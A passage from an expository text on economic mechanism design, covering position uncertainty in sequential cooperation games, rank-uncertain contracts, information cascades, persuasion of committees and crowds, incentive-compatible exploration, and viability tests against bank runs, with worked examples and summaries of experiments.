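| Average | 4 | 3 |

An agent that moves first and defects lowers its own payoff, because the other agent gets the warning and defects as well. An agent cooperates if R is at least (T + P)/2, and here R is 4 and (T + P)/2 is 3. An agent that gets the warning knows that the other has defected, and it punishes willingly because defecting then gives it 1 and cooperating gives it 0.

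With these payoffs, an agent is willing to cooperate as long as its probability of being second is at most 75 per cent, so the coin doesn't have to be fair.

This is still only partial implementation, because "always defect" is an equilibrium too. An agent who expects the other to defect and hears no warning concludes that it must be first. If it cooperated, the other agent would also hear no warning, draw the same conclusion and defect.

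Nishihara, Kagihara and Watanabe (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Observable Defection*, tested this two-agent game in the laboratory. The warning increased cooperation when the cooperative equilibrium was risk-dominant. Here, that means cooperating unless warned has a higher expected payoff than always defecting for an agent who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. With our payoffs, that agent expects 2.25 from cooperating unless warned and 2 from always defecting. If R were 3, cooperation would still barely be an equilibrium, but the agent would expect only 1.75 from cooperating unless warned and still 2 from always defecting.

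The condition on R stays the same with more agents if each agent chooses one action to play against all the others, and the designer warns all agents who have yet to move as soon as anyone defects. An agent who defects then gets T from each agent before it and P from each agent after it. If it doesn't know its place, it expects half of the others to have moved before it. With five agents, cooperating gives 4 × 4 = 16, while defecting gives 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12 on average. An agent who knew it was last could get 20 by defecting.

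Other payoffs may support only partial cooperation. *The Expected Number of Cooperators in the N‐Person Prisoners' Dilemma* (Nishihara, 2008) shows that the expected number of cooperators is highest when all agents use a kind of trigger strategy, and that in some cases even this equilibrium does not produce full cooperation.

### Seeing only a few predecessors

Nishihara's scheme needs someone to watch every agent and pass on news of a defection. Gallice and Monzón (2018) do without this go-between in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*. In their model, n agents decide in random order whether to put 1 into a common fund. The fund multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among all n agents, whether or not they contributed. Since r is between 1 and n, everyone is better off if all contribute, but each contribution returns only r/n to the agent who makes it.

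Before choosing, each agent sees how many of its m immediate predecessors contributed. The first m agents have fewer than m predecessors, so they can work out their places. The rest know only that they come after the first m.

In the cooperative equilibrium, agents contribute unless they see a defection. With ten agents and r = 2.5, an agent who has seen only contributions can expect to get 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 by contributing, since everyone else will contribute too. If it defects, its successors will also defect, and it gets 0.25 for each predecessor. An agent who knew it was in one of the last three places would get at least 1.75 by defecting, so it would defect, and contributions would unravel.

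An agent who doesn't know its place has to average over the places it might hold:

| Predecessors seen | Possible places | Average number of predecessors | Payoff from defecting | Lowest r for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 to 10 | 5.5 | 1.375 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 4 to 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.5 | 1.625 | 2.86 |

Agents contribute as long as they see no more than three predecessors. Seeing more people contribute makes an agent less willing to contribute, because it learns that it is further along the line. In general, the agent contributes if

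r − 1 ≥ (r/n) × (n + m − 1)/2, or equivalently r ≥ 2n/(n − m + 1).

Agents who know they are early can influence more successors and gain less by defecting, so they contribute under the same condition.

Gallice and Monzón prove that if r is any lower, nobody contributes in any equilibrium. An agent's contribution can at most make all its successors contribute when they otherwise wouldn't. The plan above already gives agents that incentive, so no other plan can give a stronger one. Above the threshold, there is also an equilibrium where nobody contributes, since an agent has no reason to contribute if its successors will defect whatever it does.

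### What to do after seeing a defection

An agent who sees a defection might try to restore cooperation by contributing. Suppose m is 2 and the agent sees one contribution and one defection, without knowing which came first. If its immediate predecessor defected, the next agent will see that defection and defect whatever this agent does. If the defection came earlier, the next agent won't see it, and will see two contributions if this agent contributes.

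But in that case two agents must have departed from the plan, one by defecting and the next by contributing after seeing a defection. If departures are rare mistakes, one departure is far more likely than two. The agent concludes that its immediate predecessor defected and that it cannot restore cooperation by contributing, so it defects. The same reasoning applies to larger samples.

If agents see only one predecessor, an agent who sees a defection can restore cooperation by contributing, because the next agent will see only that contribution. When r is above 3 − 3/(n + 1), an agent would want to do this every time. But if everyone forgave every defection, nobody would have a reason to contribute. In equilibrium, agents forgive with a probability that makes them indifferent between contributing and defecting. With four agents and r = 3, this probability is about 53 per cent.

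### Ranks in a contract

Unlike our designer, a firm can pay people to comply. Suppose two workers each have a task, and a project succeeds only if both tasks get done. Working costs a worker $300 and guarantees that their task gets done, while a worker who shirks completes it half the time. The firm cannot see who works and can pay bonuses only if the project succeeds. It wants both to work in every equilibrium.

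If one worker is sure the other will work, working raises the chance of success from 50 to 100 per cent, so a $600 bonus is enough. But if both are offered $600, they may both shirk, because a worker who expects the other to shirk can raise the chance of success only from 25 to 50 per cent and so needs $1,200.

A firm can "divide and conquer" by offering one worker slightly more than $1,200, which makes working worthwhile whatever the other does. The second worker knows the first will work, and so works for slightly more than $600, bringing the total to just over $1,800. Segal developed this kind of strategy for contracts in which one party's choice affects the others. Winter showed in 2004 that if everyone can see the contracts of a team like this one, the cheapest scheme that guarantees effort pays even identical workers differently.

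Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, reduce the cost by keeping the offers private. A worker who thinks there is an even chance that the other will work needs $800, which is less than the $900 average of the two bonuses in the public scheme. That worker needs $400 less than one who expects the other to shirk, while a worker who is certain the other will work needs only another $200 less. Giving both workers some assurance therefore costs the firm less than giving one worker full assurance and the other none.

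To create this belief, the firm secretly draws a whole number from 1 to 100. It gives that number to one worker, chosen at random, and the next number up to the other. A worker with number 1 gets the $1,200 bonus, one with number 101 gets $600, and everyone in between gets $800. Each bonus also includes a little extra to break ties.

The numbers start the same kind of contagion as the private messages to the two investing firms. A worker with number 1 works regardless, and $800 is enough for a worker with number 2, who is equally likely to be paired with a 1 or a 3. Workers with higher numbers follow in turn. The average cost is $1,602, and it approaches $1,600 as the range of numbers widens.

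Identical workers now almost always get the same bonus. Halac and colleagues prove that this is the unique optimum in the limit, so treating them differently would cost the firm more. If the workers' costs differ, the firm still does best to leave them unsure of their rank, unless the difference is large, in which case it puts the higher-cost worker second for certain.

### Successors in one case, predecessors in the other

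Both schemes work by making an agent average its gain from complying over the places it might hold in the order, but they differ in the place where it would prefer to refuse. The table shows the gain in the two-agent dilemma and in the contract with an $800 bonus.

| Place | Dilemma: gain from cooperating | Contract: gain from working |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | −$100 |
| Second | −1 | +$100 |
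| Either, equally likely | +1 | $0 |

In the dilemma, an agent cooperates because it may have a successor who would punish it for defecting, so the designer has to worry about an agent who finds out that it is last. In the contract, a worker relies on predecessors it may have, so the firm has to worry about a worker who finds out that it is first.

In the dilemma, agents must actually move in order, and later agents must learn something about earlier choices. The workers can choose simultaneously, as under sequential obedience. The contract also guarantees effort in every equilibrium, while the bad equilibrium always remains in the dilemma.

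### What people do in the laboratory

Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position uncertainty in a sequential public goods game*, tested the model with 96 subjects, most of them students at Lancaster University. They played ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round and r = 3. In each round, a subject either put 10 tokens into the common fund or kept them. There were 32 subjects in each of three treatments:

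| Treatment | Average contribution, as a share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Place hidden, two predecessors seen | 68% |
| Place hidden, one predecessor seen | 72% |
| Place known, two predecessors seen | 58% |

Hiding subjects' places in the order raised contributions, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that nobody will contribute when places are known, but after seeing two contributions, subjects who knew their places still contributed 74 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when places were hidden.

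Subjects who did not know their place and had seen two defections still contributed 27.5 per cent of the time, where the theory predicts zero. When subjects saw only one predecessor, who had defected, they contributed 54 per cent of the time, close to the predicted 53 per cent. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 41 per cent of subjects in that treatment contributed regardless of what they saw and only about 26 per cent followed the theory. A mixture of fixed habits and occasional mistakes could produce the same average.

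Riyanto, Roy and Wong (2025), in *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, ran a larger test with 288 students in Singapore. The students played 40 rounds in groups of eight under one of six treatments. With r = 5, about five of the eight contributed, both when places were hidden and when everyone knew their place and saw all earlier choices. This was clearly more than when everyone chose simultaneously, so seeing predecessors raised contributions, but hiding places did not raise them further.

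The number of predecessors seen made no difference either. With r = 3 and five predecessors visible, nobody should contribute in theory, since the threshold is 4. Yet subjects who had seen only contributions still contributed about 60 per cent of the time. *See No Evil*, a 2011 discussion paper, fits this pattern. It finds that when the returns to joint effort are increasing, letting each agent see only its immediate predecessor is at least as effective as full transparency.

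Riyanto and colleagues found no effect, but with only 36 groups in all, their experiment could have missed a modest one. Subjects also stayed in the same group for all 40 rounds, which may have given those who knew their places a reason to build up goodwill, although they couldn't identify one another. The usual decline in contributions over the rounds did seem slower when places were hidden.

Vyrastekova and Funaki (2018) tested Nishihara's mechanism directly in *Cooperation in a sequential dilemma game*. They told some subjects only whether anyone before them had defected, which makes full cooperation an equilibrium. They also told other subjects their place in the order, which rules that equilibrium out. The subjects who knew their place cooperated more often than those who did not.

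In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025), 85 subjects played a five-person prisoner's dilemma and saw the choices of up to two predecessors. They cooperated 37.6 per cent of the time after seeing two cooperators, 38.8 per cent after seeing one and 44 per cent after seeing none (including first movers). The differences were not statistically significant. About 30 per cent of subjects fitted the theory, and most of the rest were free riders.

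The incentive to cooperate in that experiment was small even in theory. A subject who did not know their place in the order and saw two cooperators could expect 2,000 points from cooperating and 1,900 from defecting, provided that all successors followed the plan. Since real successors cooperated about equally often whatever they saw, a selfish subject had nothing to gain by cooperating to influence them.

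Together, these experiments support showing people what others have done more strongly than they support hiding people's place in the order. Many people contribute even when they know they are last, so the unravelling that hiding their place is supposed to prevent is much weaker than in theory. Hiding it could still matter among more consistently selfish agents, such as competing firms, but these experiments did not include them.

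### Can places stay secret?

If subjects had taken their turns in real time, those who waited longest would have known that they were near the end of the order. Riyanto and colleagues therefore asked each subject to state in advance what they would do after every sample they might see, and a computer then worked out what happened. A charity that phones its donors one by one cannot use this method.

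An accurate clock can eliminate all cooperation, even if agents can rarely infer their exact place from it. Suppose the designer approaches the first of our two agents at a random hour from 1 to 10, and the second an hour later. An agent approached at hour 11 knows it is second and defects. An agent approached at hour 10 may be first, but then its successor will come at hour 11 and defect anyway, so it has nothing to gain by cooperating and defects too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier hour, back to hour 1.

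The hours work like the firm's numbers, except that defection spreads instead of work. The worker with the lowest number was sure to work, and all the others followed. Here the agent with the latest hour is sure to defect, and the others follow. Drawing the times differently does not help if there is a known closing time, because at the latest hour when anyone would still cooperate, every possible successor will defect.

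The designer can avoid this with a method that works only if the campaign has no deadline. The designer tosses a coin every hour and approaches the first agent when the coin first lands heads. After the first hour, an agent who hears no warning always thinks there is a one-third chance that it is first. Defecting is then worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 5, or about 3.67, which is less than the 4 it gets by cooperating.

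Imprecise information about an agent's place does less damage to the plan than exact knowledge of it. Gallice and Monzón let each agent receive a private signal of its place that is correct with some probability and otherwise equally likely to show any other place. The hardest agent to persuade is one whose signal shows the last place. With ten agents who each see two predecessors, the plan works without signals if r is at least 2.22. If the signal is right half the time, r must be at least 3.64, and if it is right 90 per cent of the time, about 7.6. As long as the signal is not perfect, some r below 10 is high enough.

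Agents may also learn their places from each other. In the dilemma, an agent who has already cooperated has reason to hide this, because a partner who knew would defect. It could also claim that it hadn't acted yet, so talk alone reveals little. But if agents who had not yet acted could prove it, and everyone expected them to, an agent who offered no proof would reveal that it had already acted.

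The firm has a similar problem if workers can voluntarily show each other their contracts. Halac and colleagues show that it then loses the whole benefit of rank uncertainty, so in our example it would again pay $1,800. They suggest that this helps explain why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay.

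## When a predecessor's action carries information about the state

An agent may care whether others complied because their actions change its payoff, as in the investment game, or because their actions carry information about the state. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, study agents who care for both reasons, such as voters in a sequential election, and find that they may still herd. To isolate the second reason, we start with agents whose payoffs don't depend on others' actions.

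### A limit that observation cannot raise

Suppose ten judges take turns giving a verdict on the same defendant, and each cares only whether her own verdict is right. As in the prosecutor example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and a judge convicts if her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. Later judges see earlier verdicts, but no judge has any information of her own.

Whether a judge learns from the prosecutor's tests, from earlier verdicts or from both, her possible beliefs must average to 0.3, so she convicts at most 60 per cent of the time, the same limit as for a single judge. Ten judges therefore give at most six guilty verdicts on average. The prosecutor can reach that limit by publishing the result of the best single test, which leads all ten judges to give the same verdict.

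Earlier judges knew only what the prosecutor had told them, so their verdicts can't reveal anything about the defendant that the prosecutor couldn't have disclosed himself. The prosecutor also can't use later disclosures to reward or punish a judge, because each judge acts only once and later verdicts don't affect her.

But judges who observe earlier verdicts can also convict fewer defendants. Suppose the prosecutor runs a separate test for each judge, and every test flags all guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, the first judge convicts 60, half of them innocent. The second judge sees those verdicts and convicts only the defendants her own test also flags, 30 guilty and about 13 innocent. By the tenth judge, almost no innocent defendants are convicted, and the conviction rate is down to 30 per cent.

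### How a cascade starts

Agents with private information can learn things from each other that the designer didn't tell them. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the standard model in 1992. Suppose people decide in turn whether to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The gain from adopting a good product equals the loss from adopting a bad one. Each person has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees earlier people's decisions but not their signals.

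When signals are equally accurate in both states, a good signal and a bad one cancel out, as Wang (2011) notes in *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching*. A person therefore only has to track the number of good signals she knows about minus the number of bad ones.

Ann goes first and follows her signal. If Bob's signal disagrees with her decision, the two cancel out and he is indifferent, in which case we assume he follows his own signal. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol can tell that both had good signals. Even if her own signal is bad, the good signals outnumber the bad by one, so she is 70 per cent sure the product is good and adopts it. Since she would have adopted either way, Dan learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

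*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which an agent's best action does not depend on her private information. Here a cascade starts as soon as the count reaches +2 or −2. Two consecutive signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel and the process starts again. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or 15.5 per cent. If agents wrongly cascade on adoption, every later agent adopts the bad product, even though together they may have enough private information to identify it as bad.

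Here people end up making the same choice only because each thinks it is probably right. Unlike the people in Eaton and Krause's coordination cascades, they don't benefit from choosing the same thing.

### Delaying the cascade

A designer who wants people to choose correctly can hide early decisions. Sgroi (2002) called the people who must then decide alone "guinea pigs". Suppose the first ten people can't see each other's decisions, so each follows her own signal, and everyone afterwards sees all ten. The majority is right 85 per cent of the time. In another 10 per cent of cases the ten split evenly, and learning starts afresh. Overall, the eventual cascade is right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent when every decision is visible from the start.

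The guinea pigs make three mistakes on average, about one more than if they had seen each other's decisions. Better decisions by the next eleven people offset that extra mistake, and the improvement for everyone after them is a net gain.

When people can choose when to act, some may go first and inform the rest without a designer arranging it. In Wang's model, one group decides immediately while the others wait to see what it does. If 1,000 people could invest and the first group has only five members, five investments are strong evidence that the investment is good.

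When information is costly, people who see earlier decisions may stop investigating for themselves. Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2018), in *Crowd Learning without Herding*, find that a planner must then balance hiding and revealing what others did. In *Social Learning with Questions* (2018), by contrast, everyone sees the full history, and the designer privately questions selected agents to break up cascades that may be wrong.

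*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) defines learning as efficient if the expected number of mistakes stays finite with infinitely many agents. No disclosure rule can achieve this with our 70 per cent signals, however many decisions it hides. An agent's decision is informative only if she follows her own signal, and then she is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If infinitely many agents do so, they make infinitely many mistakes. If only finitely many do, there is always some chance that everyone after them is wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is still infinite.

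Brandl and colleagues prove a similar result for signals that can be arbitrarily strong but rarely are. The more precisely the planner informs an agent, the less her action depends on her private signal, and the less the planner learns from that action. Paying agents to go against the crowd doesn't solve the problem unless the planner has an unlimited budget. The obstacle is the agents' incentives, since a planner who could dictate how they respond to their signals could always make learning efficient.

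A regulator could instead leave all decisions visible and make the private signals less precise. Each person then knows less, but Arieli, Babichenko and Hann-Caruthers show in *The Positive Effect of Garbling on Social Learning* that the crowd may be more likely to end up right. The regulator can fix the best such policy in advance, without needing to watch what people do.

In our example, this kind of policy can't help. A decision to adopt carries information only if a bad signal would have led to a refusal, so the prior belief can be no higher than 0.7. One more good signal raises that belief to at most 0.845, which is already the accuracy of an ordinary cascade. But when signals can come arbitrarily close to proving one state but not the other, regulation can sometimes raise the probability of a correct herd from barely above one half to nearly one.

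Showing only some actions may not have the predicted effect. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, reports an experiment in which subjects saw how many predecessors had invested but not how many had declined. In theory, this rules out cascades in which people ignore good signals and refuse to invest, but such cascades occurred anyway.

### What seeing the past is worth

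*Value of History in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2025) defines the value of history as how much an agent gains by seeing predecessors' actions in addition to her own signal. This value is zero if private signals fully reveal the state, since she has nothing left to learn from others. It is also zero if private signals reveal nothing, since her predecessors' actions carry no information about the state.

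They show that history is most valuable when each private signal either reveals the state or says nothing at all. Let ε be the probability that it says nothing, and suppose adopting gains 1/2 in the good state and loses 1/2 in the bad one, with the two equally likely. An agent on her own gains only if the state is good and her signal reveals it, so she expects (1 − ε)/4. Agent i, who sees all her predecessors, can adopt if the state is good and at least one of the first i signals has revealed it. Her expected payoff is (1 − εⁱ)/4, so the value of history is

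(ε − εⁱ)/4.

For the second agent, this is highest when half of all signals are empty. For the tenth, it is highest when about 77 per cent are, because even then at least one of the nine predecessors probably learned the state.

The form of the signals matters as well as their accuracy. Suppose a signal reveals the state 40 per cent of the time, and a lone agent guesses in the remaining cases and is right in half of them. She then chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she always received a signal that was 70 per cent accurate. But in a long line of agents who see earlier actions, the first kind of signal eventually leads everyone to the right choice, while the second leaves a 15.5 per cent chance that they settle permanently on the wrong one.

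Sato and Shimizu also consider a firm that sells access to the history. Buyers would be best off if their private signals revealed the state, but then they would have no reason to buy the history. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would like 76 per cent of private signals to be empty.

### Starting a herd

A designer who wants agents to adopt a product whether or not it is good may prefer to start a herd. Suppose 20 products in 100 are good and private signals are right 80 per cent of the time. Everyone adopts only if the public belief that the product is good is at least 0.8, because an agent with a bad signal then at least breaks even. The designer can reach this belief immediately by endorsing the 20 good products and 5 of the bad ones. Each agent then adopts 25 of the 100 products.

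The designer does better by disclosing nothing until the first agent has decided. The first agent adopts if her signal is good, which happens for 16 of the good products and 16 of the 80 bad ones, or 32 in all. The designer can then base its disclosure partly on her decision and still get every later agent to adopt in 25 cases. Waiting therefore adds seven adoptions by the first agent without losing any later ones.

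If signals are right only 70 per cent of the time and 30 products in 100 are good, the designer no longer gains by waiting. The first agent would adopt 42 of the 100 products on her own signal, but almost 43 if the designer started the herd at once. *Persuading Crowds* (2022) calls the immediate policy "single disclosure" and derives a condition for when it is best, based on the frequency of private signals near the extreme.

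In these examples, the designer adds its own disclosure to signals it doesn't control. *Herd Design* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) lets the designer choose how the private signals are generated. Each agent gets an independent draw and sees earlier actions, and the designer cares about what agents do in the long run. As in the example of the ten judges, giving every agent an independent copy of the test that is best for a single listener works badly, because together the copies reveal the truth.

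The prosecutor can still get arbitrarily close to 60 per cent with a very different set of signals. Most judges get weak evidence of innocence. A few get evidence of guilt, with stronger evidence being much rarer than weaker evidence. So when a judge convicts, her evidence was almost certainly only just strong enough, and her successors' belief in guilt rises only slightly above 0.5. Further convictions can raise that belief until weak evidence of innocence no longer changes anyone's verdict, and every later judge convicts. Otherwise, acquittals gradually lower the belief to nearly zero. Since the final beliefs must average 0.3, the judges end up always convicting in almost 60 per cent of cases.

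With more than two actions, the designer may fall short of the one-listener optimum. Arieli and colleagues give exact conditions, which depend on how wide a range of beliefs, measured in log odds, supports each action. Suppose the designer wants agents' beliefs to end up in a narrow range, but they must first cross a wider range that supports a different action. Signals weak enough not to carry beliefs past the narrow range are too weak to change what agents do in the middle of the wide one. Their actions then reveal nothing to later agents, and learning stops.

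### When somebody has to try the unknown option

So far, the designer has either had all the information it needed from the start or been able to get it with a test. Sometimes the designer can learn how good an option is only if an agent tries it. A navigation app needs drivers on every route to identify the fastest one, but no driver wants to take a route that is probably slow.

*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a planner who wants to maximise agents' average payoff. Agents arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option pays the same unknown amount to everyone who chooses it. In the paper's example, option 1 pays R₁, drawn uniformly from −1 to 5, and option 2 pays R₂, drawn uniformly from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so agent 1 chooses option 1, and the planner observes the payoff. Later agents know their place in line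 but otherwise learn only what the planner tells them.

If the planner publishes every result, agent 2 tries option 2 only if option 1 yielded less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise she chooses option 1, and so does everyone after her. An agent who sees that option 1 yielded 3 has no reason to try option 2, which yields 0 on average, even though thousands of later agents could benefit from what she would find out.

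The planner can get more exploration by recommending option 2 to agent 2 whenever option 1 paid at most 1. Agent 2 then knows only that R₁ is between −1 and 1. Its average in that range is 0, the same as option 2's, so she is willing to follow the recommendation.

Agent 3 is easier to persuade because agent 2 may already have tried option 2. The planner recommends it to her either because it has proved better than option 1 or because it wants her to be the first to try it. She can't tell which. Let i₂ = 1 be agent 2's cut-off, let iₜ be the highest R₁ at which the planner asks agent t to explore, and let μ₂ be the average of option 2. For each agent t after the second, the constraint is

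E[R₂ − R₁; R₁ ≤ iₜ₋₁ and R₂ > R₁] ≥ E[R₁ − μ₂; iₜ₋₁ < R₁ ≤ iₜ].

Each side is an average over all cases, with a case counted as zero when the condition after the semicolon fails. The left side is the gain from following a recommendation based on experience, and the right side is the loss from being the one who explores.

For agent 3, option 1 paid at most 1 in a third of cases. In half of those, option 2 proves better, by about 2.53 on average, so the left side is 1/3 × 1/2 × 2.53 = 0.42. With a cut-off of i₃, the right side is (i₃² − 1)/12. The two are equal when i₃ is about 2.46. Repeating the calculation gives the whole plan:

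| Agent | Is the first to try option 2 if option 1 paid | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 1 | 33% |
| 3 | Between 1 and 2.46 | 24% |
| 4 | Between 2.46 and 3.57 | 18% |
| 5 | Between 3.57 and 4.45 | 15% |
| 6 | Above 4.45 | 9% |

Kremer and colleagues put agent 3's cut-off at 3.23 and finish with agent 4, but their calculation leaves out the one-half probability that option 2 proves better.

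From agent 7 onwards, everyone gets the better option, with an average payoff of 2.6. If the planner had published every result, late agents would have averaged only 2.25. The number of explorers doesn't grow with the number of agents, because the expected loss from exploring, across all cases, is at most the difference between the two options' averages, here 2, and each agent after the second can take on at least 0.42 of it. With a finite number of agents, the planner doesn't explore when option 1 is already very good. With 100 agents, the cutoff is a payoff of about 4.07, above which the remaining agents would gain too little to justify the loss.

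The plan works only if there is some chance that option 1 yields less than the average of option 2. If option 1 always yielded at least that average, agent 2 would never explore. Agent 3 would know that a recommendation to try option 2 couldn't be based on anyone's experience, so she would refuse too, as would everyone after her.

Hiding agents' places in the line helps here too. If an agent thinks she is equally likely to hold any place, she wants what is best for the average agent, as the planner does, so she is willing to follow the plan that the planner would impose if it could give orders. If she knows only roughly where she is, such as whether she is driving before or after the rush hour, the outcome falls between this one and the one where she knows her exact place.

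When payoffs vary from one agent to the next, the planner needs many trials to judge an option. Kremer and colleagues show that the planner can still bring the average loss towards zero by giving blocks of agents the same recommendation. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) studies this harder case and describes later work in which agents can also see the recommendations their friends received.

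A platform that learns gradually about a new product can use the same method by recommending it more often than the evidence justifies. Suppose 40 of 100 products are good, consumers try a product only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good, and the platform has so far identified 5 of the good ones. Of the other 95, 35 are good. The platform can recommend the 5 and a random fifth of the rest, which adds 7 good products and 12 bad ones, so a recommended product is equally likely to be good or bad. Once the platform has identified 10 good products, it can recommend a third of the rest. It therefore makes very few unjustified recommendations at first, makes more as it learns, and stops when a product looks too poor to be worth testing. Full transparency may be better if the platform doesn't know what each consumer gives up by trying the product.

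Consumers who write reviews may face the planner's problem themselves. Smirnov and Starkov (2024) point out in *Designing Social Learning* that consumers must buy a product before reviewing it, so a reviewer who cares about future buyers has to weigh informing them against getting them to try it.

These calculations assume that people maximise their expected payoff and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *For the 'Greater Good'*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) propose a recommendation policy meant to maximise the group's welfare and show that, in theory, it is robust to well-documented departures from these assumptions.

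### Persuading a committee one member at a time

In a committee, members' votes affect each other's payoffs because a project needs enough support to go ahead. One member's approval can also persuade another by what it reveals. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, study a sponsor who needs a group's votes and can choose whom to approach first.

Suppose each member gains 10 from the project if it suits her and loses 10 if it doesn't. She can find out whether it suits her by reading the sponsor's report, at a cost of 2. If p is her probability that the project suits her, she expects 10p − 10(1 − p) from approving it without reading the report, and 10p − 2 from reading the report and approving only if the project suits her. If she alone decided, she would reject the project without reading the report when p is below 0.2, read the report when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and approve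 without reading it when p is above 0.8. If there were no report, she would approve when p is at least 0.5.

Suppose two members must both approve, and any project that suits member 2 also suits member 1. If the project suits member 1 with probability 0.6 and member 2 with probability 0.45, the sponsor should give the report to member 1. If she approves, the probability that the project suits member 2 rises to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, so member 2 approves without reading it. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The project passes 60 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent if member 2 is the one who reads the report.

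| Member 1's probability | Member 2's probability | Who should read the report | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 | Member 1 | 60% |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | Member 2 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Member 2 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | Member 1 | 25% |

In the second row, member 1 is more favourable than in the first, but the project is less likely to pass. She is so keen that she would approve it without reading the report, so member 2 learns nothing from her approval. In the third row she would read the report, but her approval would raise member 2's probability only to 0.43, which isn't enough for member 2 to approve. In the last row, member 2 would never approve on her own. But approval from another sceptic raises member 2's probability to 0.6, so adding a member with a veto makes the project more likely to pass.

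Persuasion cascades require members' interests to be related. If the project's value to one member is independent of its value to the other, neither learns anything useful from the other's approval, so the sponsor has to persuade each separately.

In a larger committee, the sponsor should approach a member who would read the report and whose approval would persuade the most reluctant member whose vote it needs. If several members qualify, it should choose the most favourable. Suppose four members must all agree, the project suits them with probabilities 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4, and a project that suits one member also suits everyone more favourable. The first member wouldn't read the report. The second would, and her approval raises the last member's probability to 0.4/0.75, or 0.53. The sponsor therefore needs to convince only her, and the project passes 75 per cent of the time.

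The sponsor can sometimes do better still by hiding whether anyone has read the report. Suppose the project has a 0.4 probability of suiting each of two members, rising to 0.8 if it suits the other. If one member reads the report and the other knows it, the project passes 40 per cent of the time. The second member then expects a comfortable gain, which the sponsor can exploit by secretly giving the report to one member, chosen at random, only 62.5 per cent of the time and otherwise asking both to approve without reading it. A member who doesn't get the report can't tell whether the other has it, and on average she just breaks even by approving. The project now passes 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 = 62.5 per cent of the time. Caillaud and Tirole point out that this fails if the members talk before they vote, since they would then discover when neither had read the report.

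## Coordination over time: public tests, warnings and conditional disclosure

A sponsor can approach the members of a committee one by one, but a bank can't do this with thousands of depositors, and no depositor can follow what all the others are doing. However, everyone can usually see whether the bank is still open, which is evidence of how strong it is and how many people have already withdrawn. A designer who wants depositors to leave their money in can use this evidence.

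### Testing whether the bank can still survive

*Diffusing Coordination Risk* (Basak and Zhou, 2020) studies a very large number of agents who act one after another, at fixed times, without seeing what anyone else has done. Each decides whether to attack, here by withdrawing a deposit from a bank. The state θ is the bank's strength, measured as the percentage of deposits it can pay out, and the bank fails if withdrawals exceed θ. Whatever depositors do, the bank fails if θ is negative and survives if θ is 100 or more.

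Each depositor has a private reading of θ. Suppose all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, readings are spread evenly within 5 points of the true value, and a depositor stays only if she is more than 70 per cent sure the bank will survive.

Without disclosure, the depositors in effect act simultaneously, and in equilibrium they withdraw if their reading is below 72. A bank with a strength of 70 then just survives, because readings range from 65 to 75 and 70 per cent of them are below 72. A depositor whose reading is exactly 72 thinks the bank's strength is between 67 and 77, so she is 70 per cent sure it is at least 70. Every bank with a strength between 0 and 70 fails, although it would have survived if nobody had panicked.

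The designer can run what Basak and Zhou call viability tests, announcing at regular intervals whether the bank would survive if nobody else withdrew. If the bank fails a test, it will collapse whatever the remaining depositors do, so they all withdraw. Basak and Zhou prove that if the tests are frequent enough, nobody withdraws after a pass, so every bank with a strength of at least 0 survives.

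A single test at the start leaves the old equilibrium in place, because a depositor with a reading near 72 already knows that the bank could survive if no one withdrew and so learns nothing from a pass.

### From the last group back to the first

The tests divide depositors into groups according to the latest result they have heard. With 25 tests, each group holds 4 per cent of deposits. For the last group, let t be the strength of the weakest bank that could have passed the final test, given what earlier groups did.

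Suppose the members of this group withdraw if their reading is below some cut-off. Consider the weakest bank that survives their withdrawals, and let x be the share of the group that withdraws from it. This bank's strength is then at most t + 4x. At a strength of t + 4x, the lowest possible reading is t + 4x − 5. Since readings are spread evenly over 10 points, the cut-off must be 10x points higher, at t + 14x − 5.

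A depositor exactly at the cut-off knows from her reading that θ is at most t + 14x, which is 5 points above the cut-off, and from the test that θ is at least t. The bank fails only if θ is in the lowest 4x points of this range, so the chance of failure is at most 4/14, or 29 per cent. If the range is wider than 10 points, her reading also rules out the lowest part, and the chance is smaller. She is therefore more than 71 per cent sure that the bank will survive, so she stays. But a depositor at the cut-off should be indifferent between staying and withdrawing, so no such cut-off can be part of an equilibrium, and nobody in the last group withdraws after a pass.

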